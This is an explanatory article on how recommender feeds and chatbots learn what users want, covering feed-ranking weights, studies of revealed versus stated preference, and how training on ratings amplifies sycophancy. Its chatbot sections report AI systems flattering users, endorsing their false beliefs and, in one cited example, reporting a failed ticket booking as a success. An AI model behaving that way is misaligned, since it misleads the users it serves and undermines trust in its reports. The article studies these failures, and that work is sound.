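# Engineered preference satisfaction and its effects on autonomy, relationships and flourishing

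## How digital systems learn and serve what people want

Engineered preference satisfaction is the practice of building digital systems to learn and supply what each user wants, and judging the results by what the user then does or says. Video feeds, shopping recommenders and chatbots all work this way to some degree. They infer what users want from signals such as viewing time, likes, thumbs-up ratings on answers and return visits the next day, because they cannot observe it directly. Researchers in computing, psychology and philosophy disagree about how well these signals reflect what people want and how years of using such systems affect people.

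Suppose a man comes home after a quarrel with his sister and opens a short-video app. He swipes past a guitar lesson after two seconds, then watches a clip of two strangers shouting in a car park to the end, replays it and sends it to a friend. The app logs the early swipe, the full view, the replay and the share. It then picks the next video largely by how long he is likely to watch. The app shows him more shouting, and he watches for forty minutes. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, 2026) identifies watch time as the main signal in short-video feeds, and predictions of it directly affect which videos people see.

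A man describes a quarrel with his sister to a chatbot and asks whether he was in the wrong. The chatbot replies that his frustration makes sense and that his sister should have listened. He presses the thumbs-up button. The company now has the conversation and his rating, and if it trains on such ratings, later versions will be slightly more likely to give the kind of answer he approved. This process increases approval, but the data don't include how he and his sister are getting on a month later.

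### Ranking a feed

A feed draws on far more material than anyone could look at, so software has to choose and order it. The social network X has published code for its main feed, and the documentation from X (2026) sets out the steps. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for every candidate, how probable it is that this user will take each of fifteen actions: like the post, reply, repost it, linger on it, follow its author, block its author, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by their totals:

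score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights and push a post down.

The company's priorities sit in the weights. X made them public in August 2026 as part of a larger release of code, which Kumari described in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists 20 for sharing a post by copying its link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. X plans further updates, so these numbers belong to that month. Here is how they would order two posts, with invented probabilities:

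| Action (weight) | Guitar lesson | Strangers arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 10% → 0.05 | 4% → 0.02 |
| Reply (5) | 1% → 0.05 | 3% → 0.15 |
| Copied link (20) | 0.1% → 0.02 | 0.2% → 0.04 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The argument scores higher than the guitar lesson, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, a report has a weight of −234. A one-in-2,000 chance that this user would report the argument therefore lowers its score by about 0.117, which puts it below the guitar lesson. The same blog explains that the weights apply to predictions about a single viewer, not to counts of what other people did, so it is a common mistake to think that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to affect the ranking. After adding up the weighted predictions, the software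 makes further adjustments, such as multiplying the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and lowering the scores of an author's second and third posts.

Other companies use similar methods. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) describes a model that predicts whether a member will spend more than a set time on a post, and whether they will like, comment on or share it. LinkedIn weights and combines these predictions, updates the model daily on fresh data, and tracks time spent and the number of likes, comments and reshares. Meta's *Friend Bubbles Enhancing Social Discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes a feature that highlights videos friends have reacted to and has its own ranking objective, aimed at overall video engagement. Data on how people respond to the feature are continuously fed back into training, so users' responses to earlier rankings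 become evidence of what they want.

Some platforms also ask users directly about their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey, shown to random users in the middle of the video feed, in which they rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. The rules of thumb Meta had been using to infer interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users confirmed fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. Meta trained a small model to predict the survey answers, which raised precision to 63.2%, and gave that model's score a modest influence on the ranking. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures, and the company counts return visits among its measures of success, so the survey is a way to increase engagement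 as well as a check on it. Another group at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, focuses more directly on return visits in *Retentive Relevance*, which proposes asking users whether they intend to come back for similar content.

### Training a chatbot on ratings

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful, so developers then train it on human judgements, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people will prefer, and can then score answers nobody has rated. The chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

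Turning picks into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual one, Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option *c* proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of *c*), where utility means how much the person values the outcome. For two answers A and B, with utilities U(A) and U(B), that works out as

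P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

If the two answers are equally good, the formula gives 50%. With β at 1, people pick A about 73% of the time if it scores one unit higher, and about 88% of the time if it scores two units higher. β measures how consistently people choose the better answer. At zero they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the better one. Training starts from the recorded picks and searches for the scores that would make them most likely.

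This treats mistakes as random noise, which averages out over enough choices. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stress that people depart from ideal choice in systematic ways, and systematic errors do not average out. If raters tend to favour answers that take their side, for example, the reward model will score such answers higher. This is one way sycophancy can arise, which is a chatbot's tendency to affirm or flatter the user when this is not warranted.

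Many people bring personal matters to these systems. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 adults matched to the UK census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% had used products made for companionship. The participants had signed up for a month of conversations with a chatbot, so they may have been more willing than most people to use one. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI for companionship. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems each week for any purpose.

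### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

"What people want" covers at least three things. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from behavior such as clicks, watching time and purchases. The idea comes from economics, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe its promise as letting an observer derive what people prefer directly from what they choose. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a rating or an instruction. A reflective preference is what a person would endorse wanting after informed thought.

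The man with the video app has all three kinds of preference, and they conflict. His viewing reveals a preference for clips of strangers shouting. If a survey had interrupted him, he would have asked for guitar lessons, which he has been meaning to take up again. If he had thought the evening over knowing the facts, including how late it got and how he felt afterwards, he would have wanted to put the phone down after ten minutes and ring his sister.

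Feeds rely mainly on revealed preference, supplemented by surveys. Training on comparisons uses stated preference, since raters say which reply is better. The distinction is sometimes unclear. A like, for example, is both an action and a small public statement, and feeds count it as engagement. Reflective preference is harder to measure than either because it depends on thinking that the person may never do. No log contains it, so any system that uses it has to estimate it from something else.

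### Two senses of reinforcement

"Reinforcement" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the training of a machine or to the habits of a person. In machine learning, it means training by reward. A chatbot's answers receive numerical scores, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like those that scored highly. In psychology, reinforcement is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. When a man opens an app and sees a gripping clip, the clip rewards him, and he learns to open the app a little more readily.

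Reinforcement learning in a machine and the reinforcement of its users' habits can happen separately. A ranking model can learn by predicting logged actions, with no reward signal in the technical sense, and the feed it orders may still strengthen a habit of scrolling. A chatbot can be trained extensively with reinforcement learning on algebra problems without changing its users' habits. The two processes become linked when the machine's reward depends on how people respond, because training then favours whatever people find rewarding.

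What people find rewarding can also differ from what they enjoy. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. In the trial that followed their survey, Kirk and colleagues had participants talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it behaved like someone seeking a relationship. At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Over the same weeks, participants grew sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of that rise came in the final week, however, when they were about to lose daily access.

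### The worry and the case against it

The worry about these systems is a chain of four claims.

1. The signal is a poor guide to what people want.
2. Serving the signal changes what people want.
3. The change weakens people's government of their own lives and their close ties.
4. A person whose wants the system satisfies may still live worse.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, a chatbot developer, argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current chatbot training treats users' momentary preferences as a reliable sign of what will benefit them in the long run. They think this assumption fails for thinking skills, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency. As one example, they cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, which found early productivity gains alongside a gradual loss of expertise. They add that training on approval is only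 one of several causes.

These claims need separate evidence, and that evidence is uneven. Meta's survey supports the claim that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want, at least when simple rules are used to interpret it, and an audit of Twitter's feed tested for the same problem. On ratings, Kirk and colleagues conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers train on overestimate how much people will continue to approve of relationship-seeking behaviour from AI. Neither result shows that a system has changed what anyone wants. A feed could misjudge a person's desires for years without changing them, and a system could also change a person for the better, as a good teacher does. The claim that a satisfied person may live worse is partly philosophical, since some theories of well-being define living well as getting what one wants.

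The opposing case starts with the benefits to users, many of which Denton and colleagues themselves list: less mental drudgery, relief from loneliness, a place to rehearse a hard conversation, and emotional support at any hour, including for people who would feel ashamed to see a therapist. They describe these benefits as real and cite evidence that companion chatbots can improve long-term well-being for people who already have a moderate circle of friends. Engagement also need not conflict with users' own judgements of value. In Meta's test the two rose together, roughly as one would expect if people tend to return to things they value.

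One objection to serving people's reflective preferences is that it is presumptuous. Adults choose how to spend their evenings, and anyone who says a man did not really want the videos he watched is claiming to know his mind better than he does. The claim is hard to check because nobody can observe a reflective preference, and a designer who tries to serve one may end up serving their own taste. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), cited by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, showed that we cannot tell from behaviour alone, even if we favour simpler explanations, whether a person is pursuing their goals imperfectly or systematically acting against them. Anyone who corrects for people's mistakes must therefore rely on some assumption, beyond the behaviour itself, about what counts as a mistake.

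That result is awkward for both sides. Taking behaviour at face value also requires an outside assumption, that people make no systematic mistakes, and a company that gives a copied link forty times the weight of a like has already decided which of a user's actions should count most. The charge of presumption is strongest against a designer who overrides what users do and say because of what they would supposedly want on reflection, and much weaker against one who asks them.

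## What people do and what they say as evidence of what they want

Ranking videos by predicted watch time relies on the revealed-preference assumption that people who keep watching want to watch, and that a longer session means a happier user. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party to show how this assumption can fail. A guest sits in front of a bowl of potato chips and, without quite noticing, eats nearly all of them. The host could reasonably conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping the host will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have safely refilled it.

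Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform can make its users worse off even if it tries only to make them happy, because it observes how much they consume and has little or no data on what they get out of it. Critics often blame the failings of social media on companies that put advertising revenue ahead of their users, but this argument does not depend on that motive.

### A model with two selves

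Kleinberg and colleagues model the party mathematically. A user sees items one at a time, and two selves share control over whether the user continues. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p the item grips it, and the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self looks ahead. After each item, it stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, it gains nothing more that session. Until then, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also means giving up W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. The reflective self can end the session only when the current item fails to grip the impulsive self, but it alone decides whether to open the app.

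A session therefore has two stretches. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then comes an overrun, in which the user has had enough but keeps going for as long as each item grips. The overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two stretches gives

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

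expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Here are some values with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Grip (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Expected items | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 29 | −9 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 21 | 19 |

A user who gets through 19 items may gain almost nothing and one who gets through 21 may gain a great deal, even though their sessions are almost the same length. In the row with 29 items, welfare is negative, so a user who can foresee that doesn't open the app, and the firm records zero items.

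Suppose a firm starts from the first row and gradually makes its content more gripping without making it any better. Sessions lengthen from 11 items to 20 as p rises to about 0.91. At that point the user's welfare has fallen to zero, and any further increase in p makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. They suggest that this is why people sometimes announce that they are deleting an account they have been using heavily. The user's departure baffles the firm, because every measurement was improving until then.

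More grip can raise welfare, because gripping items may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with p, say as 2 + 0.4p, then welfare climbs from 10 when p is zero to 11 when p is 0.5, then declines and reaches zero at sessions of about 24 items. If p is always zero, the impulsive self plays no part, so longer sessions do mean happier users and the revealed-preference assumption works as intended. But a firm sees only the features of its content and the resulting behaviour. It can't observe p, q or v, or learn which of them has changed from an experiment that compares session lengths. The effect of a design feature also depends on the content, so autoplay does little harm in a stream of items people value but a lot in a stream of items they merely can't stop watching.

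The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do, because Kleinberg and colleagues don't measure p for a real feed. Their welfare formula also leaves out the utility that the impulsive self gets from gripping items, because they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This settles a philosophical question by definition, and someone who thinks a mindless half-hour is worth something in its own right would calculate a smaller loss. The model also leaves out habit, which other researchers have studied in experiments on self-control. In the model, yesterday's viewing doesn't make today's items harder to resist.

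### An audit of Twitter's feed

A direct way to check the assumption is to ask people about the posts that a ranking picks for them. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American users of Twitter (now X) for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension copied the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking had picked for each person, while hiding the page. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together, and participants recorded, for each tweet, the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, participants also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

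The chronological set serves as a baseline because it reflects the user's deliberate choice of whom to follow. If the ranked tweets are angrier than the chronological ones, the user's taste in accounts can't fully explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility to the other side (0.24). They made readers feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The researchers had predicted that the ranking would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that the company tests its rankings for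 whether people come back. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Participants rated the ranked tweets 0.06 SD higher than the chronological ones overall, but they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological political tweets. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking served users' revealed preferences and not their stated ones. The ratings of political tweets support that conclusion, but participants rated the ranked feed as a whole slightly higher. That is a small gain for so much prediction, though it is not evidence that the ranking worked against users.

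Milli and colleagues then simulated an alternative feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. This stated-preference feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, and people had reported feeling happier after reading its tweets. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

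The researchers reduced this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random. The feed then contained much less hostility and no longer tilted further towards the reader's own camp. The simulation also had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might happily accept civil posts from opponents, but the pool may have contained few such posts.

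The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and each session captured a single moment. Over time, a ranking also influences whom people follow, so even the chronological baseline partly reflects the ranking's past suggestions. X has since changed how it ranks posts, so the exact figures describe an earlier system.

### Which actions match people's values

A newer audit separates the kinds of behaviour used to rank posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked participants about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and security, and had a language model label the values expressed in each post. They compared participants' values with those in the posts using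 a correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orderings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same ordering).

People's values matched the posts of the accounts they followed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But their values correlated negatively (−0.15) with the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican correlation was slightly positive. So the finding that X promotes posts at odds with users' values is well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

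Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what participants did over the following 24 hours. Reposts agreed best with people's stated values, at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans. Likes came next, at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies showed almost no agreement, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. This makes sense if people repost what they endorse and often reply to object. A ranking that treats a reply as a strong sign of interest would then show users more of what they object to, which may provoke more replies.

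The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal. Documentation from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, and the ratio was still ten to one in the weights X published in August 2026. However, the explanation needs more testing, because it rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested the mechanism with an experiment that could establish cause.

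### Letting people design the feed

Researchers have also asked people to construct a feed instead of judging one. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who got news from social media. To measure revealed preference, they gave participants one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. To measure stated preference, they then showed participants eight more posts of the same types and asked them to divide ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they would want in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but while scrolling they had engaged with both about equally.

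Twenty participants went on to an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three imaginary young people (an activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a conservative) and arranged posts from a set of fifteen into a feed for that person. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement (likes, comments and shares) less than random orderings did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and most found the feeds more satisfying than the engagement ranking. The feeds included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, which seems to contradict the Twitter audit.

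The results may contradict each other because Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked what someone else ought to see. People may be more even-handed about another person's reading than about their own. One participant in the second study put Fox News and CNN side by side so that the imaginary reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. The study doesn't show whether she or anyone else would keep to such a feed for a month.

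Kim and colleagues also left out the four eligible people whose coins and reactions didn't conflict, because they wanted to study how people understand the conflict, not how common it is. Four of the twenty people in the final group still produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news outlets were reliable, so they chose attention-grabbing posts by mistake.

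*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 400 people each designed their own feed of posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first wrote a short description of what they wanted. Half then answered a chatbot's questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what tone or quality the posts should have. The other half wrote a second description, following instructions that covered the same points. Software built a feed from each description, and participants compared their two feeds without knowing which was which.

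| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had the interview liked 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, compared with 50% in the feed based on their first description. The share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. Written instructions made no reliable difference, so the benefit apparently came from being asked follow-up questions.

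One participant had asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours without saying which sports. The first feed was mostly about soccer. When the interviewer asked, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and liked the second feed, which drew on the interview, much better. Popowski and colleagues call this an articulation gap, meaning that people know roughly what they want but don't foresee the decisions that a usable description requires. More detail could also make a feed worse. Some people found the interview feed repetitive, and some had specified so much that few suitable posts remained.

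The interview also seems to have changed the participants' standards. Those who were interviewed rated the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues think the questions made people more exacting. If so, the interview changed people's preferences as well as uncovering them, and a survey may also change the preferences it measures. The study compared feeds based on two stated preferences, but did not compare either feed with one ranked by engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) makes that comparison for feeds ranked by values that users select.

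### Products people use and wish away

Even when impulse and provocation play no part, a person's fully deliberate choice can hide what they want if the value of using a product depends on who else is using it.

A student may join an app because all her friends use it, even though she would be better off if nobody had it. With invented numbers for how well her life goes, she would be at 10 if nobody had the app. If everyone else used it and she didn't, she would miss invitations and jokes and be at 4. Joining brings her back up to 7. She would then need compensation worth 3 to leave on her own, but she would also give up as much as 3 for the app to disappear for everyone. Someone who observed only her use of the app would conclude that she benefits from it.

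Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that was designed to detect such cases. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told students that they would later pick an amount at random and offer it for a real deactivation, but only to those whose answers implied they would accept. They then asked how much students would need if others at their university were also receiving offers to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate together.

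| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

By the usual measure, TikTok and Instagram are worth about $50 a month to their users, but their average value is negative when the question is whether the app should exist at all. Students who didn't use the apps were even keener to see them go, and 83% of TikTok's non-users and 56% of Instagram's would pay something for it. Among users who wanted a joint deactivation, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Only 5% would have preferred a world without Maps, an app with no social side that the researchers asked about for comparison.

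Which app shows the stronger result depends on the question. In the payment task, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app. When asked whether they would prefer to live in a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. Bursztyn and colleagues report that individuals' answers to the two questions were closely related, but the totals differ enough to warrant caution. The questions also differ in substance, since a student might welcome a month's break shared with the whole campus and still not want TikTok to disappear. The sample included only students, who use these apps heavily and live close to the people they use them with. The average for Instagram was also small.

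Even with those reservations, the experiment reveals a problem that the two-selves model leaves out, one that doesn't require an impulsive self. A student could know exactly what an evening on the app will bring, decide calmly to use it, and still wish that it didn't exist. Neither better self-control nor a feed that perfectly matched her individual preferences would help her, because she wants other people to stop using the app as well.

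### What can go wrong with asking

Researchers can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from behaviour, which can mislead. Answers also have weaknesses, several of which appear in the studies that rely on them.

People may describe themselves as they would like to appear. It is easy to tell a researcher that one prefers fact-checked news, and a person who enjoys watching others argue may not want to admit it. Partly for this reason, Kim and colleagues had participants curate for an imaginary person. This removes some of the pressure to flatter oneself, but it measures what participants think is good for that person rather than what they want themselves. Self-flattery may also have affected the Twitter audit, to an unknown degree. Some people who said they didn't want angry political tweets may have meant that they didn't want to be the sort of person who wants them.

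Survey answers are also scarce. A feed records behaviour on every item it shows, but most users never answer a survey, and nobody could answer one about every post. Platforms therefore train models to predict what people would say, as Meta did with its survey about video interests. A ranking based on predicted answers inherits the model's errors and may rely on much of the same behaviour that the survey was supposed to correct. Long questionnaires can also tire respondents. Milli and colleagues asked about twenty tweets in a row and excluded people who failed attention checks, but couldn't rule out fatigue among the rest.

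The wording of survey questions also matters. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that several platforms said at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link. The results depended on how the platform phrased the question and how it measured retention, such as by videos viewed or separate visits. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence on this. A company with a dozen candidate questions can therefore choose the one whose answers best predict return visits and present this as listening to its users.

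People also answer from limited knowledge. The two participants who couldn't tell reliable outlets from unreliable ones sincerely wanted trustworthy news but chose badly. The sports fan left out the most important part of the request. Someone who has only ever used feeds that rank by engagement may find it hard to say what they would like instead. Preferences can also change from day to day. One of Kim's participants remarked that people might feel liberal on some days and something else on others. If so, the answers people gave last month are a poor guide to what they want today.

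### The case for behaviour

These weaknesses make up much of the case for watching what people do. Behaviour is plentiful and current, and it reflects tastes that people can't describe or would rather not mention. It also involves a sacrifice, since a man who spends an hour on guitar lessons gives up whatever else he could have done with that hour, which he doesn't do by telling a survey that he wants lessons. A designer who gives more weight to what people say than to what they do may end up with a feed of worthwhile articles that nobody opens.

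The evidence against clicks and viewing time doesn't apply equally to every action. In Epstein's data, the accounts people followed matched their stated values, and so did their likes and reposts. These actions are more deliberate than lingering on a video or sending an angry reply, and a ranking algorithm could give the quicker reactions less weight without surveying anyone.

Return visits may be better evidence of what people want than session length. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so anyone who opens it expects to gain something. A long session could be mostly time the user didn't mean to spend, but a user who keeps coming back has judged the experience worthwhile even with that time counted. Milli and colleagues cite a recommender by Agarwal and others that applies this principle, using the timing of people's return visits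 to estimate what they value. The principle depends on users foreseeing their own behaviour accurately and not returning out of habit. It also fails for the students in the TikTok experiment, who came back because everyone else was there.

That experiment still supports using behaviour as evidence of what people want, because its main result came from choices with money attached. The result couldn't have come from the apps' own records, since neither TikTok nor Instagram gives users the option of leaving together. A choice is evidence only about the options a person had, and in a video feed those are usually watching the next video or closing the app.

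## What chatbots learn from users' approval

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer expresses a preference, but it shows only that the user liked that answer just after reading it. It doesn't show why they liked it, what they would have thought of a different answer, or whether the advice worked.

For many requests that is enough. A person who asked for a recipe without nuts can see whether the ingredients include almonds. Ratings are less informative when the reader can't judge the answer on the spot. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that tries to book a ticket, gets an error message the user never sees, and reports success. The user has good reason to approve of that reply until the missing booking is discovered at check-in. People may also reward an answer for taking their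 side, as the man who asked about the quarrel with his sister may have done when he liked a reply based only on his own account.

Turning ratings into a single reward loses more information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this treats preferences as fixed and independent of context. It also merges specific judgements, such as whether an answer is accurate, into a single measure of how much people liked the answer.

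### How training amplifies a mild preference

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1 and rewards r in place of utilities. It makes the chance that raters prefer A to B a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of the reward gap:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula can also be inverted to calculate the reward gap from the share of votes. If 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to a frank one, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

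Developers then adjust the chatbot to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from the model they started with:

average reward − b × (distance from the original model)

Here b is the strength of the penalty, and the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the known form of the best solution. In this solution, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/b), then rescales the results to add up to one. The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of exp(reward gap/b).

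Suppose the original model was equally likely to give the flattering and the frank answer. The raters' 60% preference then has these effects:

| Penalty strength (b) | Odds multiplied by | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

With b at 1, the chatbot flatters people about as often as raters preferred it. With b at 0.1, a chatbot that originally flattered people half the time gives about 58 flattering answers for every frank one, and the 40% of raters who preferred frankness almost never get it. One that originally flattered people one time in twenty would do so three times in four.

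The same arithmetic can work against flattery. If 60% of raters had preferred the frank answer, training with b at 0.1 would have cut flattery to 2%. Flattery can also fail to gain even when raters choose it more often than not. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over each of nine clumsy corrections 60% of the time, but over a tenth, well-explained correction only 1% of the time. Across all ten comparisons they pick flattery 54% of the time, but the average reward gap slightly favours correction because the formula converts a near-unanimous preference into a very large gap.

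These calculations describe an ideal case, with unlimited ratings and perfect optimisation. Real training only approximates it.

### What counts as sycophancy

Affirming or flattering the user is sycophancy only when it is unwarranted. Agreeing with someone who is right doesn't count, and neither does comforting someone who is grieving. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that an assistant can be supportive and still offer criticism, so a warm tone alone doesn't make a response sycophantic.

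To make sycophancy measurable, Shapira and colleagues restrict it to cases where the user states or implies a false belief. They define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses such a belief. Errors the model would have made without any hint from the user don't count.

Measuring sycophancy against a correct answer works well for questions such as which country grows the most rice. It works less well for a quarrel between siblings, because somebody first has to decide who behaved badly, usually after hearing one side. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticized the research for not evaluating how people perceive the answers. They also pointed out that the word traditionally describes someone insincere for personal gain. Applied to a chatbot, it describes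 a pattern in the answers and need not imply a motive.

### What raters reward

The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared and used a language model to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature influenced the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, but so was truthfulness in the main analysis. The effect of any single feature on an answer's chance of being chosen was at most about 6 percentage points.

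Even a six-point advantage can have a large effect after training. By the formula above, a feature that wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons has a reward gap of 0.24. With b at 0.1, training would multiply the odds that a response has that feature by about 11.

Sharma and colleagues also tested answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A reward model can therefore give honest answers lower scores partly because they don't explain the mistake.

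Optimising against that reward model had mixed results. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: giving in to a wrong answer the user suggested, and repeating a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and more often slanted its feedback towards what they liked. It was already sycophantic before that stage.

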